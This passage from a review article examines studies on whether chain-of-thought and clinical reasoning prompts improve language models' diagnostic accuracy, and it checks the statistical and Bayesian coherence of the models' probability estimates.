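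The way an experiment scores lists can also favour one style. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, for instance, gives the differential format credit for its top five answers, while the standard format offers a single diagnosis.

### Asking the model to examine its own thinking

Another approach is to have the model look for weaknesses in its own judgement. *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* (Esmaeilzadeh, 2025) tested six prompts on three reasoning models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). One, the metacognitive prompt, included the question "What biases might influence your judgment?" and another about what remained uncertain. Others had the model imagine a discussion between several professions or consider safety first. Clinicians scored the responses out of 110 without knowing which prompt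 had produced them. Responses to the metacognitive prompt averaged 73.2, compared with 72.1 for the safety-first prompt and 64.8 for a plain request for analysis. On diagnostic accuracy alone, worth 25 of the 110 points, the metacognitive prompt scored 18.7 and the plain one 16.3.

It is hard to tell from these numbers whether the prompt changed any diagnosis. The study used only five cases, including a simple urinary infection and a family dispute about a feeding tube for a patient with dementia. Most of the marks were for qualities such as ethical reasoning, communication and attention to safety, and a prompt that asks for doubts and possible biases will bring more of these into the response. The metacognitive responses were also longer, averaging 847 words against 612, although Esmaeilzadeh found only a weak correlation between length and score.

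The statistics have problems too. Each model answered each case once per prompt, so there are 15 responses for each prompt. Esmaeilzadeh calculates that the study needed 64 per group to detect a medium-sized effect, but then contradicts this by stating that 15 per group gives more than 90% power to do so. Esmaeilzadeh also reports p < 0.001 for the difference between 73.2 and 64.8, but the published standard deviations give a p of about 0.1 for two independent groups of 15. Matching the responses by case and model could lower that figure. The safety results are harder to explain, because the reported rates of critical problems, 16.2% for the plain prompt and 8.9% for the safety-first one, don't correspond to whole numbers of responses out of 15.

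Other small studies also draw firm conclusions from weak contrasts. *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis* calls the prompting strategy a core determinant of accuracy, yet reports no overall difference across the methods. With the CoT prompt, the model ranked the right diagnosis first in 55% of cases and among the top three in 82%. The figures for human experts were 61% and 76%.

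The most helpful reasoning style may depend on the kind of problem. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) tests a simpler task than diagnosis, deciding whether a statement follows from a clinical text. Prompts that guided the reasoning improved the score by up to 14 points over the strongest prompts without worked examples. The choice of prompt accounted for 44% of the variation in scores overall, but for an average of 35% within each type of reasoning. The paper's interpretation is that prompts change which kinds of problem a model handles well. If the same holds for diagnosis, an average over mixed cases could hide the fact that a style helps with multi-step cases and hurts with simple recognition.

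### Newer models and training on the styles

None of these studies repeats the four-style comparison on a reasoning model, and the result could easily differ. A reasoning model may work through the case in its own way before starting the analysis the prompt requested, so the prompt might shape only the part the user reads. That analysis would then be more likely than GPT-4's to explain an answer the model had already reached.

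The most recent comparison, *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026), examines the form of the written reasoning. It gave 50 NEJM cases to five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, under three prompts. The first asked directly for a differential diagnosis with probabilities. The second made the model argue against its leading diagnosis before giving a revised answer. The third, structured reflection, asked the model to summarize the problem, test each diagnosis and decide whether to defend or change it. GPT-5.4 then converted each of the 750 chains into a graph, in which points represent findings and diagnoses and lines represent relations such as "supports" or "argues against".

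The structured reflection prompt asked for reasoning that separates one disease from another, and the model produced about a third more of it. The prompt did not make the chains for similar cases more alike. Patel had expected that a model with stable ways of reasoning, like an experienced doctor's illness scripts, would produce similar graphs for two patients with related diseases. Under structured reflection, the average similarity was 0.460 for both related and unrelated cases.

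This null result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the similarity score could easily miss real consistency in the medical content. About 89% of the score came from the general shape of the graphs, which hardly depends on the disease. When Patel shuffled the labels in the graphs at random, similarity was 0.466, no lower than for related cases. A separate measure of content alone found slightly more overlap between related cases, though the overlap was close to zero for all of them. Patel does not report accuracy for each prompt, so it is unclear whether reflection changed any diagnoses.

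Some developers now train models on the reasoning styles instead of asking for them in the prompt. In *MMedExpert-R1*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write chains of thought in the four styles of Savage and colleagues. They discarded those with wrong answers, had medical professionals check that the rest followed the assigned style, and used the resulting 3,900 examples to train models that read both text and medical images. In their appendix, all four styles lead to the same diagnosis, fibroadenoma, for a single breast lump.

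The smaller of Ding and colleagues' two models improved from 20.90 to 23.35 on a difficult set of medical questions with images. The styles alone can't account for most of that gain, because the team also trained separate models for different medical specialties and merged them. The most relevant comparison is between ordinary reinforcement learning, which scored 21.35, and a version with the clinical reasoning guidelines, which scored 21.90. The team did not train a separate model on each style, so the difference of about half a point can't show whether any particular style helped.

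## Experiments comparing step-by-step prompts with direct answers

Savage and colleagues found that asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 15 points, and that asking it to reason in a clinical style added at most 2 more. Few later studies have found such a large gain. Some found a small gain, several found none, and in the largest comparison, asking for step-by-step reasoning made most models worse.

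### Early results on examination questions

In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) tested InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on three sets of medical questions. They compared a direct prompt with five chain-of-thought prompts, including "Let's think step by step" and "Let's derive the differential diagnosis".

| Questions | Direct | CoT (average of five prompts) |
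|---|---|---|
| MedQA: US licensing examination | 46.0% | 46.1% |
| MedMCQA: Indian entrance examinations | 44.0% | 40.4% |
| PubMedQA: yes, no or maybe, from a research abstract | 73.2% | 59.9% |

MedQA is the closest of the three datasets to diagnosis, and chain-of-thought prompting made no difference on it. MedMCQA questions average 13 words, which leaves little to reason about, and PubMedQA gives the model the text that contains the answer.

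Although the prompts scored equally on MedQA, they must have produced different answers to a fair number of questions. When Liévin and colleagues took a majority vote over the direct prompt and the five CoT prompts, accuracy rose to 50.0%, which could only happen if the prompts led to different mistakes.

Google researchers got a similar result with Flan-PaLM, a model about three times the size. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, the paper that introduced Med-PaLM, examples with written reasoning did no better than plain questions and answers on the same three sets. Self-consistency did help on MedQA, raising the score to 67.6%.

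With GPT-4, written reasoning was more useful. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori and colleagues (2023) raised its MedQA score to 90.2% with a method called Medprompt. Medprompt finds solved questions similar to the new one, adds reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them, runs the new question several times with the options in a different order, and picks the most common answer. They attributed 3.4 points to the written reasoning. In a 2024 follow-up, *From Medprompt to o1*, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96% with a simple prompt, and adding worked examples lowered its score.

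Medprompt has been less reliable outside examinations. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, tested it on 36 teaching cases. One task was to select every listed disease that the findings could not rule out. GPT-4o's score fell from 68.6% to 59.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 62.3% to 47.6%. But Gemini's score for choosing diagnostic tests rose from 46.5% to 71.5%.

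The scoring makes these numbers hard to interpret. A model earned credit for each correct option it selected and lost nothing for wrong ones, so a prompt that made it more selective could lower its score even if its judgement improved. The differential diagnosis comparison also used only about 25 cases, because Chai and Zomorrodi reserved the rest as a source of examples.

### A simulated conversation with a patient

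In *Large Language Models Perform Diagnostic Reasoning* (Wu, Chen and Chen, 2023), InstructGPT played a doctor who had to gather the findings by questioning a patient, whereas an examination question supplies them all. The same model played the patient, working from a written profile. The doctor asked questions until it was ready to choose from a list of 49 diseases.

The standard prompt contained two complete conversations as examples. The new prompt, called DR-CoT, used conversations in which the doctor pauses before most questions to list the findings so far and rank the possible diseases, then asks a question to narrow the list. DR-CoT improved diagnostic accuracy by 15%, and by 18% for patients whose first complaint differed from the one in the examples.

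This is one of the largest gains from a CoT prompt in diagnosis, but it may not come from better reasoning about the evidence. The model asked different questions under the two prompts, so it often made its diagnosis from different facts. In a small human evaluation, it asked more critical questions with DR-CoT. One could separate the effect of the questions from that of the reasoning by removing the written reasoning from both sets of finished conversations and having the model diagnose from each set with the same direct prompt. If the diagnoses from the DR-CoT conversations were still better, the gain would come from the questions.

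That would still matter in practice, and tests with ready-made vignettes can't detect it, because they skip the interview.

### Ninety-five models on clinical text

The largest comparison covers much more than diagnosis. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. They compared a prompt for the answer alone, in a fixed format, with a prompt to work step by step and give a detailed analysis before the result. They turned off random sampling for both.

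The CoT prompt lowered the average scores of 82 of the 95 models (86%). Of the 13 that improved, ten gained less than a point. The table shows some well-known models and the model with the largest gain, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Direct | CoT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 (44.1–45.6) | 43.3 (42.5–44.1) | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 (43.5–45.0) | 42.1 (41.3–42.9) | −2.1 |
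| GPT-4o | 44.2 (43.4–45.0) | 40.7 (39.9–41.4) | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.9 (39.1–40.7) | 36.8 (36.1–37.6) | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 34.1 (33.3–34.8) | 36.2 (35.4–37.0) | +2.2 |

Wu and colleagues wrote four more pairs of prompts and tried them on four models. Chain-of-thought prompting did worse every time, by 1.2 to 3.4 points, so the wording of the prompts doesn't explain the result.

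They also report that CoT lowers the scores of stronger models less. They divided the models into five groups by their scores with direct answers. The top group lost an average of 5.8% of its score, and the loss grew steadily to 9.9% in the bottom group. They give an R² of 0.973 for this trend, where 1 would be a perfect straight line, but that value matches a line fitted to only the five group averages, and individual models vary far more. Qwen3-32B, in the top group when it reasons before answering, lost 16%, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 gained 6%.

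The percentages are also misleading because the same loss in points is a larger share of a weak model's lower score. Measured in points, the stronger models did not lose less. In the published results, the average loss was about 2.5 points in each of the top four groups and 1.9 in the bottom group.

### Long chains and mistakes

To find out why CoT did worse, Wu and colleagues sorted four models' answers by the length of the chain and compared the two prompts on the same cases. CoT fell further behind as the chains got longer. The gap widened from roughly 5 to 15 percentage points for GPT-4o, and from 5 to 22 for Me-LLaMA, a model trained on medical text.

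One explanation is that each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Comparing the prompts on the same cases makes it less likely that long chains only reflect harder cases. But a model may also write more because it has misunderstood a record. An experiment that limited the length of the chain would help to show whether length itself causes mistakes.

CoT trailed direct answers by less when the chain included more of the medical concepts in the patient's notes. Chains that ended in a wrong answer contained more numbers, units and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count. This suggests that the models had trouble with shorthand and measurements, which are more common in real records than in examination questions.

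Wu and colleagues then used OpenAI's o3 to look for three kinds of error in chains of thought from two diagnosis tasks and one task of predicting death in hospital.

| Error | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Me-LLaMA 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported or false claims | 7.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Omitted facts | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.8% |

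A clinical expert checked 200 of these judgements and agreed with at least 97% of the errors that o3 had flagged, though this figure doesn't measure how many errors o3 missed. One typical mistake was to treat a condition from the patient's past as a current one. These counts of errors in the chains can't explain the difference between the prompts, because a model that answers directly could make the same mistakes without any written reasoning to reveal them.

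Some of the loss may come from answers that the scoring program couldn't find, rather than from worse reasoning. A model that writes a long analysis has more chances to run out of space or stray from the required format. Wu and colleagues limited their analysis of medical concepts to models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time under the CoT prompt, so some models evidently fell short of that.

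The bigger problem is that each model's result is an average over all 87 tasks, so it doesn't show whether CoT made diagnosis worse. Diagnosis is mixed with many other tasks, such as finding drug names in a note, assigning codes and summarising. Extraction tasks need little reasoning because the answer is a list of phrases already in the text. Summaries are scored by how many words they share with a reference text, which is a poor measure of reasoning.

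### Comparisons on diagnosis

Several smaller studies come closer to answering that. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the accuracy of large language models and prompt engineering*, used records from a Beijing hospital, mostly of patients with rheumatic diseases. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* and *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis* both compare a CoT prompt with a simpler one. The radiology figures below are averages over eight versions of each patient that differ in race and sex.

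| Cases | Model | Simpler prompt | CoT prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,122 hospital records | GPT-4o and three others | 82% to 83% | Not reported separately | No significant gain |
| 286 radiology cases | GPT-5 | 81.6% | 81.5% | −0.1 |
| 286 radiology cases | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 55.2% | +0.2 |
| 286 radiology cases | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.4% | 54.9% | −0.5 |
| 300 oral lesions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 55% | +6 (−11 to +24) |

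With 1,122 records, a score of 82% has a 95% interval of about 2 points either side. Exemplars raised GPT-4o from 82.4% to 85.9% (p = 0.02), so the study could detect a gain of that size, but it could easily have missed a gain of 1 or 2 points from CoT. Four quite different models scored within about a point of each other, perhaps because most of the records they got wrong lacked the necessary information, or because the models worded the diagnosis differently from the hospital. Exemplars could help with the wording in a way that an instruction to reason wouldn't.

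The radiology result is the most precise of these. Each model diagnosed every version of every case three times, and the differences between the prompts were well within chance (p = 0.78). When the models read the original images instead of written descriptions, the prompts again made no significant difference (p = 0.95). However, the simpler prompt asked for the most probable diagnosis without forbidding an explanation. Modern models often explain their answers unasked, so both prompts may have produced reasoning.

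The study of oral lesions has a different weakness, which is that its CoT prompt told Gemini to reason silently and print only its three most likely diagnoses, leaving no written reasoning to examine. With a third prompt, which told Gemini to criticise its first answer before settling on a final one, it scored 49%, the same as with the direct prompt.

The statistics in that study don't fit its sample size either. A gain of 6 points in 300 cases requires at least 18 changed results, but the paper reports only six, four in one direction and two in the other. Those six changes, the overall accuracy figures and the very wide interval would all fit a sample of 33, in which case the apparent gain is two patients.

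### When the diagnosis depends on explicit criteria

The effect of CoT can differ between diseases in the same patients. In *Real-world performance of open-source large language models in diabetes diagnosis*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the recorded diagnoses from the discharge summaries of 11,329 patients at a Chinese hospital. They gave the remaining text to a range of models with four prompts, from a plain question to a CoT prompt.

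In a test on 9,841 patients, the plain question gave the best average results for identifying the type of diabetes. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest score with this prompt, an F1 of 0.951 (0.947–0.955). F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and 1 is perfect. But 90.5% of the patients had type 2 diabetes, so a model that always answered "type 2" would also score well. With the plain question, DeepSeek-V3 answered "type 2" for 61% of the patients with gestational diabetes, the kind that begins in pregnancy. An English CoT prompt identified more of the rare types and gave the best balance between them. The CoT instruction therefore changed the diagnosis for a small group of patients, although it didn't improve the overall score.

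CoT gave the best average results for metabolic syndrome, which requires at least three of five findings, such as high blood pressure and a large waist. It mostly lowered the scores for diabetic kidney disease, which requires raised levels of the protein albumin in the urine for more than three months. A possible reason is that working through a checklist helps a model count findings but helps less when measurements are missing. The two urine measurements that define the kidney disease were each missing from about 60% of the records, so a model that checks the criteria one by one will often be unable to confirm the disease, whereas a model that answers directly can use the record as a whole.

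Yang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 list the criteria for metabolic syndrome it found before answering. In half of the cases where it identified three or more, its final answer was still wrong. They interpret this as the model failing to follow its own reasoning. Some of these errors could instead come from the answer key, which was based on doctors' recorded diagnoses. A doctor may not record metabolic syndrome in every patient who meets the definition, and the model would then be marked wrong for applying the criteria correctly.

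Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection*, also supplied explicit criteria. Their models checked the records of surgical patients, 146 at one hospital and 102 at another, for 22 complications such as pneumonia and bleeding. In the direct format, the models had to give each complication and its severity. The CoT format added a "think" field, where the models had to give their reasons first. Several general models (those without built-in reasoning) performed significantly better with the CoT format (p < 0.001).

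This result seems to contradict the losses that Wu and colleagues found on similar records. The difference may come from the task. To detect a complication, the model has to find scattered facts and compare them with a definition, and writing out its reasoning lets it gather those facts in one place. Much of the 87-task collection doesn't require this. The explanation is tentative because the studies also differ in their models, languages and output formats.

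### Models that already reason

The reasoning models in the surgical study made only small, statistically non-significant gains with the "think" field. Gao and colleagues point out that these models already analyse the case internally. The field then only adds a second, shorter account of that analysis, which might correct an occasional mistake or just restate the conclusion.

Wu and colleagues tested eleven of the Qwen3 models in two versions, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. With the direct prompt, the reasoning version scored higher in all eleven pairs, by about 2 to 6 points. Adding the CoT prompt lowered the reasoning versions' scores by an average of 1.8 points and the other versions' scores by 0.4.

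Reasoning before the answer doesn't seem to harm performance on clinical text tasks. The reasoning these models learned in training was associated with better scores, while a plain instruction to reason produced no such benefit. Some of the pairs also differ in their training, so writing a chain of thought doesn't fully explain the gap between versions.

Reasoning models also do better on difficult diagnoses, although the best-known comparison exaggerates their lead. *DiagnosisArena* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,113 hard cases from medical journals. DeepSeek-R1 diagnosed 17.8% of them correctly, 13.7 percentage points more than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was trained from. However, Zhu and colleagues had already removed every case that DeepSeek-V3 or either of two other models without built-in reasoning solved in two attempts, so DeepSeek-V3 was tested only on cases it had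 already failed twice.

Few recent studies have tested CoT prompts on the newest models. In *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 7,485 questions that are not openly available online, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training. They tried a CoT prompt only on the three models without built-in reasoning (Gemma 3, Ministral 3 and Mistral Large 3). All three improved on both parts of the examination, and Ministral 3, the smallest, gained the most.

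Cirkel and colleagues left the reasoning models out of this comparison to avoid mixing built-in reasoning with prompted reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own reasoning switched on, scored 98.4% (97.9–98.7) on the clinical part when told to reply with a single letter, so a CoT prompt could have added at most 1.6 points.

### Systems with several steps

Harder benchmarks leave more room for improvement, and the best results on them come from systems that do much more than follow a CoT instruction. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study of Microsoft's system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the NEJM, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference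 materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of doctors with different jobs. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. Others watch the cost and check for mistakes. The panel then decides whether to ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis.

Like DR-CoT, the system gathers different evidence than a model working alone would. It also uses more computation and has a built-in critic, so comparing the two provides little evidence about the effect of CoT. The system's lead over the physicians provides even less, because they also differ from it in what they know.

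*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025), an earlier report on MAI-DxO, provides a more informative comparison with the underlying model. OpenAI's o3 diagnosed about 79% of the NEJM cases correctly on its own. The standard version of MAI-DxO built on o3 reached about 80%, with test costs about 70% lower, and a more expensive version set up for maximum accuracy reached 85.5%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from o3, and the standard panel's clearest benefit was ordering tests more economically. The remaining gain can't be credited to a CoT instruction, because o3 reasons before it answers with or without the panel.

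## Checking Bayesian answers against Bayes' theorem

The Bayesian style is the only one of the four clinical styles that produces numbers a reader can check by arithmetic. If a chain raises the probability of a disease from 5% to 10% because of a symptom, the reader can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how strong the evidence from that symptom must be for the step to be right, even if the chain never states that strength.

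The theorem is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a disease are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that the patient doesn't, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the prior odds apply before a finding and the posterior odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the share of patients with the disease who have the finding, divided by the share of patients without the disease who have it.

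A test's likelihood ratio depends on its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative. The ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for a positive result and (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for a negative one.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, in a group where 1% of women have cancer. A positive mammogram has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. The odds rise from 1/99 to 8/99, which is a probability of about 7.5%. A negative mammogram has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 and lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.2%. Many people, including physicians, wrongly give the sensitivity, 80%, as the probability of cancer after a positive result.

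Real patients come with more information than one test result. *The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (2025) therefore argues that the prior, sensitivity and specificity should all come from patients with the same characteristics as the one being diagnosed. When a chain of thought uses several findings in turn, the likelihood ratio for each new finding must likewise hold among patients who already have the earlier ones.

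### The numbers in the two exemplars

The examples in Savage and colleagues' Bayesian prompt give probabilities but no likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio implied by each step is the odds after that step divided by the odds before it.

| Exemplar | Finding | Probability | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat embolism | Petechiae | 0.05% to 5% | 105 |
| Fat embolism | Altered mental status | 5% to 10% | 2.1 |
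| Fat embolism | Recent orthopaedic surgery | 10% to 60% | 13.5 |
| Dressler syndrome | Diffuse ST elevation | 0.01% to 5% | 526 |
| Dressler syndrome | Scratching sound | 5% to 10% | 2.1 |
| Dressler syndrome | Recent heart attack | 10% to 55% | 11, if the 55% refers to Dressler syndrome |

Some of these unsourced numbers are extreme. At most 100% of patients with a disease can have a given finding, so a likelihood ratio of 526 means that no more than 1 in 526 patients without Dressler syndrome has diffuse ST elevation. That might be true of the general population, but it is much less plausible for emergency department patients with chest pain, because some of them have other kinds of inflammation around the heart that cause the same ECG change.

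It is also unclear which population the priors describe. The 0.05% for fat embolism can't be the rate among patients who have just had hip surgery, because the exemplar counts the surgery later as a separate finding.

The Dressler exemplar probably assigns its 55% to a heart attack by mistake. Taken literally, though, that figure leaves at most 45% for Dressler syndrome, which makes a heart attack more likely than the diagnosis the chain gives.

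A model can learn the form of a Bayesian update from these examples, but not the calculation. In Wei and colleagues' arithmetic exemplars, each number follows from earlier ones. Here nothing connects 5% to 10%, so the model can only imitate the pattern. Each example starts with a tiny probability, raises it after each finding, never lowers it, and finishes a little above half.

Both exemplars also give the final diagnosis in their first sentence. A model that copies them will choose a disease before it writes any number, and the probabilities that follow can do little except support that choice. A better exemplar would specify which patients the prior applies to, give a likelihood ratio with its source for each finding, and work through the calculation for at least two diseases.

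### Rules for a real update

Nobody knows the exact likelihood ratio of most findings, but it is still possible to test whether a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that the numbers could all be true together. A real Bayesian update follows these rules:

- The final probability is the same whatever order the findings come in, although the intermediate values may differ.
- The probabilities of diagnoses that exclude each other add up to at most 100%.
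- Related findings don't count as if they were independent, and repeating a finding adds nothing.
- The diagnosis given as most likely is the one with the highest final probability.

In the chest-pain case, the inflamed sac around the heart causes both the ST elevation and the scratching sound, so the two findings are related. Suppose that each has a likelihood ratio of 10 on its own and that the prior is 5%. Treating them as independent gives a combined ratio of 100 and a probability of 84%. If the two signs always occur together, the second adds no information, and the correct probability is 34%. *BayesPath* (2026), a paper on a system for reading pathology slides, mentions a common remedy called tempering, which reduces the influence of each observation.

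The exemplar for Dressler syndrome gives the scratching sound a likelihood ratio of only 2.1. The chain doesn't show whether this is a sensible allowance for the overlap with the ST elevation or just a convenient step from 5% to 10%.

### Estimates before and after a test

In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 five short cases that 553 clinicians had answered in an earlier survey. GPT-4 answered each case 100 times. The table shows the median estimates in percent, first for GPT-4 and then for the clinicians, with the scientific reference values in brackets.

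| Case | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 72 / 80 (25–42) | 95 / 95 (46–65) | 25 / 50 (10–19) |
| Breast cancer | 1 / 5 (0.2–0.3) | 8 / 50 (3–9) | 0.2 / 5 (under 0.05) |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 3 / 10 (1–4) | 69 / 70 (2–11) | 5 / 5 (0.4–3) |
| Urinary infection | 26 / 20 (0–1) | 90 / 80 (0–8) | 5 / 5 (0–0.1) |
| Hypothetical test | – | 2 / 95 (2) | 0 / 5 (0) |

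GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians before the test and after a negative result. After a positive result, it was more accurate in two cases, about as accurate in two and less accurate in one.

GPT-4's probability estimates for cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, are incoherent. Its median estimate rose from 3% to 69% after a positive stress test, but it also rose, to 5%, after a negative one. A positive and a negative result can't both raise the probability, because the probability before the test is a weighted average of the probabilities after each result. These are medians over many runs, so some individual runs may have been coherent. GPT-4 also gave the positive result far too much weight. The medians imply a likelihood ratio of about 72, while the reference ranges suggest 2 or 3.

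The breast cancer estimates look much better, but the 8% after a positive result is within the reference range because two errors roughly cancelled. GPT-4 started from a prior several times too high and used a likelihood ratio of about 9, while the reference values suggest at least 15. Its medians of 1%, 8% and 0.2% almost match the screening example above, so it may have reproduced a well-known textbook case instead of estimating the risk for the woman described.

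The hypothetical case was a basic statistics question, and GPT-4 solved it while the median clinician was wrong by 93 points. So GPT-4 could do the calculation, and its larger errors came when it had to estimate the probabilities from a description of a patient.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same five cases to o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Its estimates were similar to GPT-4's except for the stress test, where they were closer to the reference range.

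Results on hospital records were much worse. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 patients and asked how likely each patient was to have sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure. They scored how well the estimates separated patients with a disease from those without it, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The probabilities that the models stated scored 50.9 on average. The probabilities that they assigned to the answer "Yes" scored 49.9 on average and barely changed from patient to patient.

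Small changes to the description could greatly change the models' stated estimates. Adding the patient's sex cut the average gap between Llama's stated probabilities of heart failure and the actual rates from 0.77 to 0.01. Since 11% of the patients had heart failure, Llama's average estimate must have dropped by more than 50 percentage points, which is more than a patient's sex could justify. Both models are old and fairly small, so newer ones may well do better.

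### Coherence tests on other models

Researchers can also check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, which doesn't require reference values. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Zhu and Griffiths in which GPT-4 estimated the probabilities of logically related events. Its estimates systematically broke the rules of probability.

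In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured how likely models were to produce particular text, instead of asking them to state probabilities. For example, they measured how likely a model was to continue a sentence with "Jane Austen" rather than "William Shakespeare", before and after the text said that the speaker preferred social observers. They also measured how likely the model was to produce that remark about each author, which gives the likelihood ratio. The updates usually went in the right direction but were too small. For the models in their main table, the slope of actual against required updates was between 0.30 and 0.48, where 1 would be correct. Larger models were generally more coherent. None of the models tested had more than about 15 billion parameters, and the topics weren't medical.

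In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), Feng, Lu and colleagues report the most detailed test of the order of findings in medical cases. They split each of 1,050 published cases into about 26 findings and gave nine models the findings one at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case. Three other language models had marked the point in each case where the findings were enough to identify the disease.

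Shuffling the findings before the marked point changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases. Much of this happened because a model that answers early has seen different findings in each order, which isn't a failure of Bayesian updating. A fairer comparison uses only the runs that reached the marked point in both orders and so had the same evidence. In those runs, the models' probabilities for the ten diagnoses were very similar, as Bayes' theorem requires, but the final outcomes still differed in 6% to 21% of cases for eight of the nine models.

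Some of these differences may reflect general instability. When Feng and colleagues kept the findings in the same order and changed only the letters labelling the diagnoses, 10% to 29% of outcomes changed. In another test, they either repeated an earlier finding or added an irrelevant sentence such as "The weather is sunny today." The model's next response differed between these two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, although neither addition contained new diagnostic information. Either addition could have caused the difference, so the models didn't necessarily count the repeated finding twice.

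*Ask WhAI* (2025) also reports an order effect. In its experiment, language models play medical specialists and rate their belief in an infectious cause from 0 to 10. The model playing a rheumatologist gave higher ratings when the patient had seen a neurologist and then a psychiatrist than when the psychiatrist came first. This is weaker evidence, because changing the order of the visits can also change the information they produce.

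Feng and colleagues also ran seven of the models with built-in reasoning switched on. In at least 94% of cases, the models then answered before the evidence was sufficient. Accuracy fell in six of the seven, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which dropped from 70.5% to 28.5%. The models' probabilities also became less reliable. In the six Qwen models, the leading diagnosis was ahead by an average of more than 99 points, yet only 11% to 38% of the final answers were right.

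A chain might have this effect on the probabilities because once the model has argued for a disease, it is almost certain to name that disease next, however weak the argument was. A probability measured at that point mostly reflects what the chain contains. Estimating the model's uncertainty about the patient would require sampling many chains and counting the answers, as self-consistency does.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

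A model's stated probability may also not match what it does. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, including diabetes and structural heart disease. They asked the model for a probability in one conversation and, in a separate one, asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer.

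If a model's stated probability summarises all the information behind its decision, anyone who knows the probability should learn nothing more about the patient from the decision. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. The failures were modest for the stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with high reasoning, where adding the decision to the probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by about 5% on average, compared with 15% for Llama. In most combinations, the decisions still moved in the expected direction as the stated probability rose.

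Yamin and colleagues then tested whether language models follow the averaging rule that GPT-4's stress-test estimates broke. They asked the models for the probability of disease without one detail about the patient, then for the probability given each possible value of that detail, and for how likely each value was. The average of the second set of probabilities, weighted by how likely each value was, should equal the first estimate. The language models typically missed by much more than a standard statistical model did, and those that did well on decisions didn't necessarily do well on this test.

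### An agent that records its probabilities

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system that keeps a probability for each disease throughout the examination of a patient. It writes no reasoning. A model called Jev reads the record and gives a probability for every option it is offered, and a separate program follows fixed rules to choose the next test or the diagnosis. On 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases, Decision2Care was right 86.5% of the time, while agents built on language models scored between 86.1% and 91.7%.

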